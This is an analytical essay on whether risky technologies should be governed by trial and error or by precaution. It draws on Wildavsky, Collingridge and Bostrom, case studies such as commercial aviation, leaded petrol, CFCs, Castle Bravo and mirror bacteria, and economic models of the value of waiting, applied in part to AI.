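# Trial and error or caution: deciding how closely to regulate a risky technology

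## Learning from mistakes or preventing them: the two strategies

Societies deal with the dangers of new technologies in two basic ways. Under trial and error, people are free to use a technology and correct its harms as they appear. Under precaution, a government restricts a technology before anyone has proven it harmful, because the possible harm is serious. Cars were introduced by trial and error, and driving schools, seat belts and airbags came after the crashes. New medicines are now subject to precaution and have to pass several stages of trials before they can be sold. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, notes in *Towards a philosophy of safety* that a century ago manufacturers sold drugs with little testing, sometimes without even checking in animals whether they were poisonous.

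The split approach falls between these two strategies. It relies on trial and error for most technologies and keeps precaution for those whose mistakes could be catastrophic or permanent. Few of the writers below reject it outright, but they disagree about how many technologies belong in the exception, who has to prove that a technology belongs there, and whether anyone can know this early enough for it to be useful.

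### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the best-known defence of trial and error. Shortly before the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas, he had argued in "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All" that trying to eliminate risk was futile and made people less safe. Days after the accident, Wildavsky (1979) explained in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, why it had not changed his mind. He used "trial without error" to describe the rule he opposed, that nobody may try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm.

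His first complaint was that such a rule cuts off learning. Science advances more by rejecting hypotheses than by accepting them, and elections work mainly by removing officials who have failed. Machines also improve through failure. First models are unreliable, their users find the faults, and later builders remove them, but builders cannot learn from models that were never made. He thought the steam engine would certainly have failed the test. Research beforehand cannot fully replace this experience, because proving that no harm will occur means ruling out one hypothetical after another, at great expense.

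Wildavsky also denied that refusing a technology is the safe choice, since refusing one risk means accepting another. For nuclear power, he thought the useful question was how it compared with the other energy sources that people could afford within the next decade. He argued that benefits and dangers tend to be found in the same object, and in an interview he gave the example of the potato, whose peel contains both its poisons and its vitamins.

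These complaints reflect a contrast between two strategies. Wildavsky, in *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, describes anticipation as control by a central mind, which predicts dangers and prevents them before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear. Banning the sale of a drug is anticipation, while a biomedical industry that can invent drugs for unforeseen diseases is a form of resilience.

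Anticipation is the better strategy only if the authority knows what will go wrong, when, how and how much, and then acts on that knowledge. Wildavsky called these conditions rather strict. In an article for Econlib, an economics reference site, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky say the authority must know the kind of harm, its probability and a remedy that works. Resilience needs much less foresight, but it needs a large stock of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, energy, communications and organisations able to act. The article cites long-run death rates to show that rich industrial societies have grown safer. About 1,620 of every 100,000 Americans died each year in 1900–04, against 840 in 2003, and the death rate from pneumonia and influenza fell by 88 per cent. The figures show that a country can adopt a great deal of new technology and become safer, but not that resilience was the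 cause, because part of the fall came from vaccination and water treatment, which prevent harm in advance.

In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky also argued that too much anticipation would make the rare catastrophe worse. Guarding against every conceivable harm is expensive, and small producers cannot afford it, so activity gathers in a few large organisations that all respond to trouble in the same way. When something unforeseen happens, their response is likely to be both wrong and late, and society has already spent the resources it would need to recover. He preferred variety, such as several sources of energy, so that no single failure could leave the country helpless.

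Wildavsky still saw a need for prevention. He conceded that leaving everything to resilience would overload society's capacity to respond, and he wanted society to guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they arose. He said he would even want to limit nuclear power if it looked set to dominate the energy industry. A year earlier, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had argued that where the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. But there is no limit to the disasters that might occur. A society risks either failing to prevent an avoidable disaster or exhausting itself preparing for disasters that would never have come.

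### The Collingridge dilemma

Resilience works only if people can still do something about a harm by the time it appears. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, explained in 1980 why they often cannot. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what the change should be. By the time the effects are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

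Collingridge's example was the car, and *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets it out in detail. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but no one could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the dependence on a fuel that will run out. These effects are now obvious, but change is difficult because technologies come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many others. The dilemma therefore undermines both of Wildavsky's strategies. Anticipation fails because people know too little about a technology's effects early on, and resilience fails because the technology is hard to change by the time those effects appear.

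Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake comes to light quickly and costs little to undo. He also advised keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones, which is close to Wildavsky's case for variety. Croy objected that flexibility costs money, and that deciding how much of it to buy requires some prediction. A planner in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. But Croy thought that some prediction is usually possible, because most technologies lie somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The consequences of the electric car in 1990, for example, were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

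The historical record mostly supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, notes that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way. Chemists already know which pollutants combustion gives off and where they go, even when the engine is new. Over some forty years, the industrial democracies have controlled many such risks, but usually late. They put millions of dirty cars on the road, for example, and cleaned them up afterwards. The article counts this pattern as success only if nature doesn't collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime.

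The same article's account of nuclear power, the technology that Collingridge thought showed his dilemma most strongly, complicates both sides' arguments. It puts the projected deaths from radiation at Three Mile Island at zero and calls the industry's overall safety record a remarkable success, so Wildavsky's calm in 1979 looks justified. But the article credits much of that record to layers of protection that engineers built into a small number of plants because they feared a disaster, which is a case of anticipation working.

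### Mistakes that leave no second try

The case for treating some technologies differently rests on harms that would leave nobody to learn from them, or nothing left to correct. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that people formed their attitudes to risk by dealing with dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents, influenza, earthquakes, the Chernobyl and Bhopal disasters, and two world wars. Humanity has survived every disaster of these types, so the habits that grew out of them may be poor guides to a disaster that can happen only once.

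Bostrom concluded that the reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it, is unworkable for existential risks. Dealing with such risks requires foresight and a willingness to act, and bear the costs, before there is any experience to learn from. His first man-made case is the 1945 test of an atomic bomb, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a real risk because a decision has to rest on what the people making it know at the time.

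Tegmark (2016), a cosmologist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, puts the contrast more simply in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*. People invented fire and then worked out that they needed fire alarms and extinguishers, just as they thought of seat belts after inventing the car. Gaining this wisdom late did little harm, because people could catch up. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI (future systems with broad, powerful abilities), he wants the wisdom to come first, because the first attempt may be the only one.

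Both arguments are sound, but only conditionally. If a technology can cause ruin, a loss so large that no further trials are possible, people cannot learn about that loss through trial and error. Neither argument establishes which technologies can cause ruin, and Tegmark's own list shows how hard they are to sort. Armies have used nuclear weapons twice, and by his count the world has come close to accidental nuclear war more than a dozen times. Humanity survived those events and could learn from them, but it might not survive an all-out nuclear exchange. The risk of ruin seems to depend on how a technology is used, and at what scale, as much as on which technology it is.

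A second difficulty is that Bostrom's category is so narrow that a world war fought with conventional weapons falls outside it, though hardly any regulator would call such a war an acceptable experiment. The split approach therefore widens its exception to include irreversible harm, meaning harm that nobody can undo or a use that nobody can withdraw once it has spread. That is reasonable, but an exception that covers more than extinction needs some other boundary, and most of the practical disagreement is about where to put it.

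### The split approach and its opponents

Set out as an argument, the split approach has five premises.

1. Most technologies cause mistakes that people can survive, notice and correct in time.
2. Where that is so, use followed by correction brings more safety than a demand for proof in advance, because nobody can foresee most harms and because old hazards continue while new remedies wait.
3. A few technologies could cause a catastrophic or irreversible harm at the first serious mistake, and trial and error would teach its lesson too late.
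4. Regulators can pick out those few, at least roughly, before the mistake happens.
5. Regulators can restrict those few without spreading the restriction to everything else, and without creating a danger as bad as the one they prevent.

*Conclusion:* trial and error should be the rule, with precaution for technologies whose mistakes could be catastrophic or permanent.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, is the best-known current defender of *permissionless innovation*, the idea that the law should allow experiments with new technologies and business models by default. In an R Street Institute interview, *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, he calls precaution the "mother, may I" approach. But in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he accepts the most extreme precautionary controls for harms that are "highly probable,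 tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons already meet that test, and perhaps some police uses of algorithmic profiling do too. He therefore accepts premise 3, but he doubts premise 4, that regulators can tell which technologies are dangerous enough, and premise 5, that they will limit precaution to those technologies.

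Thierer's test does not settle the boundary either. Its list is joined by "or", so meeting any one item is enough, and the test would cover the car, which plainly threatens life and limb. If "highly probable" were a requirement, the test would exclude the disasters that worry Bostrom, most of which are improbable in any given year. Thierer also wants critics to prove their case with risk analysis that weighs costs against benefits. This is fair for ordinary hazards, but analysts usually estimate risk from accident records, and a disaster without precedent has none. A strict burden of proof therefore comes close to deciding the matter against them in advance. Wildavsky saw that the opposite burden has the same defect, since nobody can prove that no harm will ever occur. Bostrom warned that rules about who must prove what easily become simplistic.

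Thierer has better support for his worry that restrictions spread and stay. He cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated. Old rules may still be good ones, but the figure suggests that agencies seldom review them. *Do We Need Global Government to Address AI Risk* (2023) recalls that Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 the end of human life within the century unless a single government took control of all the major weapons. Russell was wrong, and Thierer thinks a world government would have created existential risks of its own. His concern about those risks deserves weight, but Russell's failed prediction proves less than it seems to if Tegmark is right about the near misses. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) instead favours continuous communication and coordination among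 countries, developers and professional bodies.

Others have used Wildavsky's work to oppose particular laws. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2024) drew on it to criticise SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, arguing that a government committee is badly placed to choose the right safety measures. AEI, too, is denying premise 4, or the knowledge it presupposes.

Strong precautionists, on the other side, deny premise 1, that people will correct most mistakes in time, or premise 2, that correction afterwards beats prevention. In Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir point to a wide range of social and democratic harms that followed from AI under minimal regulation. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, offers an explanation, though it criticizes reliance on the market rather than trial and error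 as such. Companies under competitive pressure may underinvest in safety, and the gravest risks of advanced AI, such as those to national security or democratic stability, fall largely on people outside the company. Wildavsky's account of learning assumes that whoever can fix a fault has a reason to do so, but when the harm falls on others, even a well-known fault may go unfixed.

Crawford and Thierer discussed the two strategies in the comments on a draft of Crawford's essay. In the draft, Crawford granted that safety has mostly been reactive and that prediction has limits (nobody guessed at first that X-rays were dangerous), but he argued that more powerful technologies require more foresight. Thierer recommended Wildavsky and quoted his warning that existing hazards continue to do harm if people give up the chance to reduce them through repeated trials. Crawford replied that he largely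 agreed, except that even one error is unacceptable when the risk is catastrophic, and there is no way to learn or recover from an error when the risk is existential.

He then added that worse risks need more analysis and planning up front. This sliding scale is probably more accurate than a clean division into two classes. The division is still useful, even if it simplifies, because regulators have to decide at some point whether a given product may go on sale. Crawford also argues that a ban on research should be either narrow, like one on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, or temporary, until scientists have worked out safety procedures, as at the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering.

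Applying the split approach to a technology starts with asking whether people could survive a mistake with it and learn from it in time. If they could, the next question is how much they would learn by trying the technology now and how much by waiting. When the worst case is very unlikely but very large, the decision-maker has to choose between letting it govern the decision, an approach associated with the precautionary principle, and discounting it by its probability. The decision-maker also has to weigh what people would lose through too much caution against what they would lose through too little. It makes sense to choose a legal instrument only after these steps. The options range from liability (the duty to pay for harm after it has happened) through supervised trials and licences to a ban. Anything allowed under limits then needs to proceed in stages, with a way to revise the rules,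 which is the subject of Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse's *Averting Catastrophe* (1986). AI has to go through the same steps, and because the term covers everything from spam filters to the most capable general-purpose models, decision-makers have to sort these systems before they judge the ones at the frontier.

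## Checking whether mistakes would be survivable and informative

People learn from a mistake with a technology only if they survive it, notice it while there is still time, work out what caused it, and then change or remove the cause. They also need the small mistakes to resemble the large one they fear. A decision-maker can turn these conditions into six tests. No single writer sets out the full list, which combines Wildavsky's account of learning through failure, Collingridge's problem of late knowledge, Bostrom's point about disasters without survivors, and an observation about rare faults from reliability engineering.

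1. Is there a limit to the harm from one error? Learning needs survivors with enough resources to act on the lesson.
2. Would anyone notice the harm? An injury that looks like ordinary illness, or that affects millions of people slightly, gives nobody an event to investigate. People carry on and take the silence for safety.
3. Would they notice it soon enough? Use grows during the delay. If a harm takes twenty years to show, people repeat the error for twenty years before the first instance teaches them anything.
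4. Could they trace it to its cause? If they can't, they will leave the fault in place or fix the wrong thing. A company that profits from the uncertainty also has a reason to prolong it.
5. Could they then correct the technology or withdraw it? A lesson is of little use if nobody can act on it. Living things can spread without further human help, and people can keep copies of anything published, including the files that make up an AI model.
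6. Do the small failures resemble the large one? Trial and error works because people usually meet cheap versions of an expensive mistake first. If the large failure comes about in a different way, fixing the small ones brings false confidence.

The sixth test is the easiest to overlook, because a good safety record seems to settle it. Epstein, a risk consultant, learned otherwise in 1991 while assessing the software for the space shuttle's main engines, as he describes in his personal essay *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*. His colleague Herb Hecht had found that in well-tested software, code that seldom runs fails more often than code that runs all the time, and with worse consequences. Testing had already removed the ordinary faults, so only those triggered by rare conditions remained. Epstein believes the same is true of nuclear plants and chemical works, though this is his professional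 judgement and he has not measured it. If he is right, a fall in minor accidents is only weak evidence about the risk of a major one.

Hecht's findings are also somewhat reassuring. All the software that failed under three rare conditions had also failed under two, perhaps less severely, and three-quarters of the software that failed under two had failed under one. This suggests that severe failures often had related, milder failures that engineers could have found by looking.

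### Commercial aviation

Airlines are the standard example of successful trial and error. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. Fatal accidents per flight fell roughly twelvefold between 1970 and 2019.

The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how crash investigation helped make flying safer. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba and killed 35 people. The airline stopped flying the type while engineers made dozens of changes to guard against every cause they could think of. Flights resumed in March, although nobody yet knew what had happened, and in April a second Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21. British investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate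 thousands of flights, until the cabin tore open. Repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal at the corner of an opening. Manufacturers designed later jets to withstand this kind of fatigue. The industry could survive the first crash, which was impossible to miss, but engineers learned very little from it until investigators traced the cause.

Aviation authorities later made it routine to trace the causes of accidents. They required flight recorders, and under international rules the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. When investigators find a fault, regulators can order repairs to every aircraft of that type or ground them all.

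The industry also learned to use near misses, which are informative because in aviation they usually have the same causes as crashes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an ambiguous clearance to descend, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. In 1976 NASA started a confidential system through which crews of any airline could report such errors.

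Accident investigation is not the only reason flying became safer. Jet engines were more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, radar and simulators improved, and regulators inspect new designs before they carry passengers. Regulators can also ground a dangerous aircraft, but they don't always do so promptly. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, investigators soon suspected software that pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Regulators warned pilots but grounded the aircraft only after a second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed another 157 people.

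### Leaded petrol and CFCs

In *Which Future?*, an essay on the risks of transformative technology, Nielsen (2026) observes that the inventors of leaded petrol and CFCs meant to help humanity. Critics made little headway because the benefits seemed so large and the harms, which were slow and hard to see, were so easy to contest.

American garages first sold leaded petrol in 1923. In 1924, workers at plants that made the additive died of acute lead poisoning. At a government conference the next year, the physician Alice Hamilton and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the fuel could slowly poison the public. Manufacturers suspended sales but resumed them in 1926, after an official committee found no good grounds for a ban. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. The United States began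 to phase out the fuel in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, 98 years after the first sale.

The delay was largely due to how hard the harm was to see. A dying factory worker is easy to notice, but a child who has lost a few points of intelligence looks like any other child, and by mid-century there were hardly any unexposed children to compare with. Paint and water pipes also contained lead, which made it harder to assign blame. The early deaths may even have misled people. Manufacturers responded by making the plants safer, which addressed acute poisoning but not the small doses that everyone else was breathing.

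People had better reason to think CFCs were safe. Chemists developed them in 1928 to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when they leaked. CFCs are neither flammable nor poisonous in ordinary use, so users saw no harm from them. The first serious warning came in 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that the gases would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Rich countries ended almost all production by 1996, and other countries did so by 2010.

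Everyday use of refrigerators would never have revealed this harm. Scientists predicted it from theory, and it was confirmed by people who had been measuring ozone for decades without knowing they would find a hole. The theory had left out reactions on polar ice clouds, so scientists did not foresee how quickly ozone would be lost over Antarctica. Governments eventually corrected both mistakes. They had time because the damage built up gradually, which nobody had arranged or could have known when the products went on sale.

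### Castle Bravo

People sometimes run a trial because they have calculated that its harm has a limit. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. As Nielsen recounts, its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The extra 9 megatons equalled about 600 Hiroshima bombs. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and caused deaths, though the number of deaths is still disputed.

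The mistake concerned the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. The designers had counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that takes part in the fusion reaction, when neutrons hit it. They had assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing, but under the intense bombardment inside the bomb it also produced tritium, far faster than they had thought possible.

Castle Bravo does well on several of the other tests. Everyone present noticed the error within seconds, physicists traced it, and designers allowed for lithium-7 in later bombs. But a margin around the expected yield based only on known uncertainties could not have covered a reaction that the designers had left out. The successful test of a large American device in 1952 could not have revealed the error either, because that device used liquid deuterium and contained no lithium fuel.

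Nielsen is glad that physicists got a different calculation right in 1946, when they concluded that a thermonuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. The comparison suggests that an ordinary calculation may be good enough if the harm would still be tolerable at several times the predicted limit, provided that the people exposed are inside the area that the larger figure would affect. If exceeding the limit would mean ruin, the calculation has to be right the first time, and people need to check it for missing processes, because repeating the same arithmetic would not have revealed the role of lithium-7.

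### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules have a handedness, or chirality. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one in small steps from existing life.

Early enthusiasts for mirror life thought it would be inherently safe. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church imagined in their book *Regenesis* a biology that would not interact with the rest of life and could be a contained space for experiments. Church later joined 37 other scientists in a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in December 2024. It argued that mirror bacteria would be dangerous because of this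 separateness.

Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they would often fail to recognise mirror bacteria. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the body clears them. Mirror bacteria that got in might survive and multiply, in people, animals and plants. In soil and water, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could feed on nutrients that have no handedness, as common bacteria already can. Most of the group were sceptical of the danger at first. They call their analysis uncertain but say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

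Withdrawal is the test that mirror bacteria seem most likely to fail. Scientists could engineer a strain to depend on a nutrient that exists only in laboratories, but Adamala and colleagues point out that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and another laboratory could deliberately remove it. Drugs, resistant crops and mirror viruses might protect particular places, but nobody could deploy them across all the world's ecosystems fast enough to stop bacteria that were spreading and evolving. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) similarly says that only a few existing antibiotics would work, and that although new drugs and vaccines for people should be possible, protecting every affected species probably would not be.

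Some scientists think the warning about mirror bacteria overstates how defenceless life would be. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported one critic's complaint that the discussion had neglected the immune system's capacity to respond and the many drugs available. Some evidence supports the critic. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* reports that a vaccine made with right-handed amino acids produced antibodies against the anthrax bacterium's capsule, which naturally contains those amino acids. But the article also says that immune responses that depend on T cells would probably fail, because the body cannot cut mirror proteins into the fragments those cells recognise. *Microbial Primer* says that some antimicrobial molecules could remain partly effective, but that probably nothing would trigger the body to produce them. These findings make universal, unresisted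 infection less likely, but they don't show that anyone could remove a mirror bacterium from the soil.

The main dissent is about timing. Zhu (2025), a biologist who builds mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, considers mirror organisms far beyond present science. His group needed nearly four years to synthesise a single mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, and is still years from success. He agrees that nobody should create dangerous organisms of either handedness, but he thinks a moratorium on basic research would be premature. He would update the rules as knowledge grows, with a checkpoint when someone first builds a self-replicating cell of ordinary handedness from biological parts. Because a mirror cell would be much harder to build, he thinks there would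 still be time to regulate.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject that plan because they see few reliable early warning signs and think the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. Recent work gives this objection some force. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes SpudCell, which University of Minnesota researchers reported in 2026. They assembled it from non-living chemical components, and it can copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. According to the article, SpudCell is not alive in the usual sense, so it probably falls short of Zhu's checkpoint. But scientists could argue about that for some time, and a checkpoint works only if people can agree that they have reached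 it.

Official opinion has moved towards prevention. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warned that the risk rises sharply once replication is possible and called for international limits well before then. A UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, but no binding global ban exists. On 28 July, NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced a ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which covers work that makes biological agents more harmful. The U.S. government's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) counts creating mirror organisms as such research. CITI Program, which provides research compliance training, notes that the policy does not outlaw privately funded work.

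Scientists still disagree about where research on mirror life should stop. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, distinguishes mirror components from anything that can replicate itself. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on most mirror molecules because these molecules could make longer-lasting drugs. WHO reports that some scientists regard the mirror ribosome as a red line, while Zhu expects it to speed up drug discovery. Adamala and colleagues consider the benefits of a complete mirror organism small and mostly available by other means, but *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, describes a speaker who expected new drugs and materials from mirror life and presented estimates of their economic value.

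### How people misuse the tests

People often wrongly call a harm reversible because a company can recall the product. Chemical companies could stop making CFCs on a fixed date, but the gases already in the air last for decades, and scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until around 2066. Filling stations stopped selling leaded petrol, but lead remains in roadside soil, and ending sales did not repair the damage it had done to children's brains. A laboratory could destroy its stock of mirror bacteria without affecting any that had escaped. Anyone who claims that a technology is reversible should have to say whether they mean its sale, people's exposure to it or the damage it has done.

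Opponents of a technology, in turn, can define "irreversible" too broadly. Every death is irreversible, so under a strict definition even the aeroplane fails, and a test that everything fails is useless for choosing. Learning from a mistake depends on whether people can stop the harm from continuing and whether the society that suffered it can recover. Counting every unknown as a failure is equally unfair, because it brings back the demand for proof of harmlessness that Wildavsky called "trial without error". An unknown is a reason to find out more, and a reason to restrict the technology mainly when the first test is also in doubt.

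Counting how many tests a technology passes can also be misleading. Even if it passes five of the six, failing the other can be enough to rule out trial and error. For example, mirror bacteria might be easy to trace to their source, but that would hardly matter if nobody could remove them.

The results depend on the institutions around a technology as well as on the technology itself. Aircraft became easy to learn from because pilots reported their errors and regulators required flight recorders, and routine blood tests might have exposed the harm from leaded petrol decades sooner. A regulator can therefore often fix a failure to notice or trace a harm by making the remedy a condition of allowing use. Failures on the first and fifth tests are much harder to repair after release. The verdicts in the table are judgements about each technology as people used it, or would use it on present knowledge.

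| Case | Limit to harm from one error? | Noticed? | Soon enough? | Traceable? | Correctable or withdrawable? | Small failures resemble the large one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial aviation | Yes, usually one aircraft | Yes, at once | Yes | Usually, from wreckage and recorders | Yes, regulators can ground a type | Often, through near misses |
| Leaded petrol | Yes for one exposure, but the harm added up over decades | Acute poisoning yes, slow poisoning no | No | Slowly, because other sources also contained lead | Sales yes, past damage no | No, the factory deaths misled people |
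| CFCs | Yes for one leak, but worldwide use caused global damage | Only with scientific instruments | Late, but in time to limit the damage | Yes, through atmospheric chemistry | Production yes, ozone recovers over decades | No, users saw no small failures |
| Castle Bravo | Yes, but far above the predicted limit | Yes, at once | Too late for the people exposed | Yes, to lithium-7 | Later designs yes, fallout no | No, the 1952 device used a different fuel |
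| Mirror bacteria | Possibly not | Uncertain, existing tools might miss them | Probably not | Probably | Probably not, once they spread | Doubtful, because mirror molecules do not replicate |

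## Comparing the value of trying now with the value of waiting

Even when people could survive a technology's mistakes and learn from them, they may do better to wait, depending largely on how they would learn about its harms. In learning by doing, people discover harms only through real use, so more use brings more knowledge. Airlines, for example, learned by flying that crews could misread an ambiguous clearance. In learning by waiting, knowledge comes from time, research and testing, without wider use. Chemists worked out the danger of CFCs from theory, and selling more refrigerators would not have helped them find it sooner. Economists have modelled both kinds of learning with AI in mind, and the advice on whether to wait can reverse depending on which kind they assume.

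### Option value

Option value, a familiar idea in investment, is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms should adopt AI, explains that a firm that is unsure of its returns and cannot recover its costs should generally demand more than a positive expected profit before it commits.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a 0.15 probability that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 5 in each period. People value the second period at 0.9 of the first (the discount factor). The expected damage is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 per period, so using the technology in both periods is worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 in the first and 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 in the second, or 0.475 in total. By this calculation, they should adopt it.

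Now suppose that research will settle by the end of the first period whether the technology is harmful, and that nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. People who wait get nothing in the first period. In the second, they use the technology only if it proves safe, which has a probability of 0.85, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. Waiting is better, even though adopting at once was worthwhile, because it gives up 0.25 in the first period but provides information worth 0.54.

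If people could withdraw the technology, they would have no reason to wait. They could use it now and stop if the results were bad, for a total of 1.015. Waiting would also be pointless if nobody were doing the research, because people would face the same decision one period later. So anyone arguing for delay has to show both that early use would be hard to undo and that somebody will learn something in the meantime.

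A limited pilot is a middle course between full deployment and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* compares the three options in terms of a firm's own profits. A pilot costs something, but the firm learns what it could not learn by waiting and can still decide later whether to deploy fully. A regulator has the same three choices, but the losses from a bad decision may fall on people who had no part in it.

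### When time reveals the danger

The best-known model of learning by waiting is in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In the model, every sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the model represents as a single event, a "disaster". Sectors using the new technology when the disaster comes suffer damage, and some of them cannot switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to give up AI language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

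Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at random, at an average rate of λ per year. Each quiet year is therefore mild evidence that none is coming, and the probability of an eventual disaster, µ, falls according to the equation

dµ/dt = −λµ(1 − µ)

µ falls slowly when disasters would take a long time to arrive (a small λ), because a year without one is then only weak evidence of safety. The decline also slows once µ is small. If µ starts at 20 per cent and a disaster would take 20 years on average, µ falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, 3 per cent after 40 and 1 per cent after 60.

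Acemoglu and Lensman assume, for simplicity, that this evidence arrives at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend the assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

The rule for adoption compares a gain with an expected loss. A sector should switch when the extra output it would get now exceeds the chance that a disaster strikes now, multiplied by the chance that the sector would be stuck, multiplied by what being stuck would cost. In symbols, it should switch when

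αQₙ − Qₒ > µλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) − (α − δ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and gₙ and gₒ are the rates at which they improve. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, δ is the damage it would do there per unit of quality, η is the chance of being stuck, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The first term in the brackets is the future output a stuck sector would lose from the old technology. The second is the future output of the new technology minus the damage. In the main version of the model, the damage is at least as large as the output, so any sector that could switch back would.

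As µ falls and the new technology's advantage grows, the left side of the rule increases relative to the right. Every sector therefore switches eventually, and the least dangerous sectors switch first.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 per cent, starting from the same quality. The discount rate is 4 per cent, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. They set the initial probability of disaster at 20 per cent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser misuses as well. Full adoption of the new technology then takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

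Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the surprising conclusion that a better technology should spread more slowly. First, they assume that damage grows with capability, so a technology that improves faster also becomes more dangerous faster. Second, when growth is rapid, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it, while an irreversible disaster would spoil all the years that follow.

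Putting their numbers into the rule shows that caution mainly delays adoption in the sectors where the damage would be greatest. The safest sectors adopt the faster technology after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one, because its advantage over the old technology appears sooner. But the faster technology takes about 48 years to reach half of the sectors, compared with about 35 for the slower one.

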